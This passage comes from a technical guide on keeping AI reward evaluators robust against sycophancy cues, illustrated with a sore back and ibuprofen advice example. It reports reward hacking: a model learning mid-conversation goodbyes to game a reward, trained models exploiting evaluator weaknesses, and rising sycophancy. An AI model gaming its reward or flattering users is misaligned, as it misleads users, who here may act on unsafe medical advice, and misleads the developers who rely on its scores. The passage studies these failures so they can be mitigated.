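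Gupta and colleagues ran further controls that are easy to copy. They fine-tuned one version of Gemma on the same target answers as in ordinary consistency training, but without any cues. This alone achieved two-thirds of the reduction in following the trained cue, so a developer who skipped the control would credit the shield with an effect that came mostly from fine-tuning. They also found that the first token of a model's output, which is often used as a shortcut for reading its choice, did not match the full written answer on up to a fifth of prompts.

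### Verifying and reweighting before removing

If the test shows that a channel carries useful information, the developer should first ask whether anyone can check that information. In the example, a program can look up ibuprofen and kidney disease in a drug reference and attach the result to the claim. The program can't confirm that the specialist approved the drug, but the evaluator can reward an answer that tells the user to follow the specialist's instructions and stop taking the drug if symptoms appear.

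A check on a decisive point should not be just one more item in a summed score, because many small merits can then outweigh a fatal mistake. *SoK* describes a Polish study in which a model judge, given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave three model-written rulings 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee had given the same rulings 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

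Han and colleagues suggest a structure that avoids this, though they did not try it. A developer could count the Love reward only for answers that are already helpful enough, instead of adding it to the helpfulness reward. A goodbye in the middle of a conversation would then earn nothing. In the sore back example, an answer would first have to avoid recommending ibuprofen and warn against it. The user's dislike of strong drugs would count only among the answers that pass, where it would favour paracetamol over the opioid. The user's taste could then affect the reward without ever making a dangerous answer score highest.

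Where nobody can check the input, the developer can try several weights for the signal, starting low. The measure used to choose between them has to be independent of that signal, which OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was not. Han and colleagues had separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and they recognized the farewells as a trick by reading samples of the conversations. For advice, the independent measure might be a small set of answers scored by doctors who had all the facts.

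Removal is the last option. Removing pressure such as "I'm sure" loses almost no information, provided the claim itself remains. Removal is also reasonable when tests show that the evaluator is no more accurate with the material than without it, or when one of the conditions for closing the channel applies.

### Testing again after training

These tests check the shield only on answers from before training. Training then favors answers that score well under the shield, and some of these will exploit weaknesses that the original answers did not expose. The developer therefore needs to repeat the matched-pair tests with answers from the trained model.

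Later training can also partly undo a remedy. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their protected models for 125 steps on ordinary instruction data unrelated to cues. All the models then followed cues more often, and on Gemma the four methods lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. The unprotected model also became more suggestible, so the protection may not have been especially fragile, but users would still get a more suggestible model. The model's starting point also matters. Gupta and colleagues cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

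In the sore back example, the developer should repeat the test with the original message, the version with the specialist's approval, and a version without kidney disease, and should read the new answers. One likely failure is an answer that mentions the kidney disease, quotes the drug reference and then gives a dose of ibuprofen anyway. Another is a model that warns everyone with a sore back about their kidneys, because the evaluator rewarded the warning and nobody checked whether it applied. An evaluator that sees only messages from people with kidney disease would fully reward that model, so the training messages need to include some from people for whom ibuprofen is a sensible choice.
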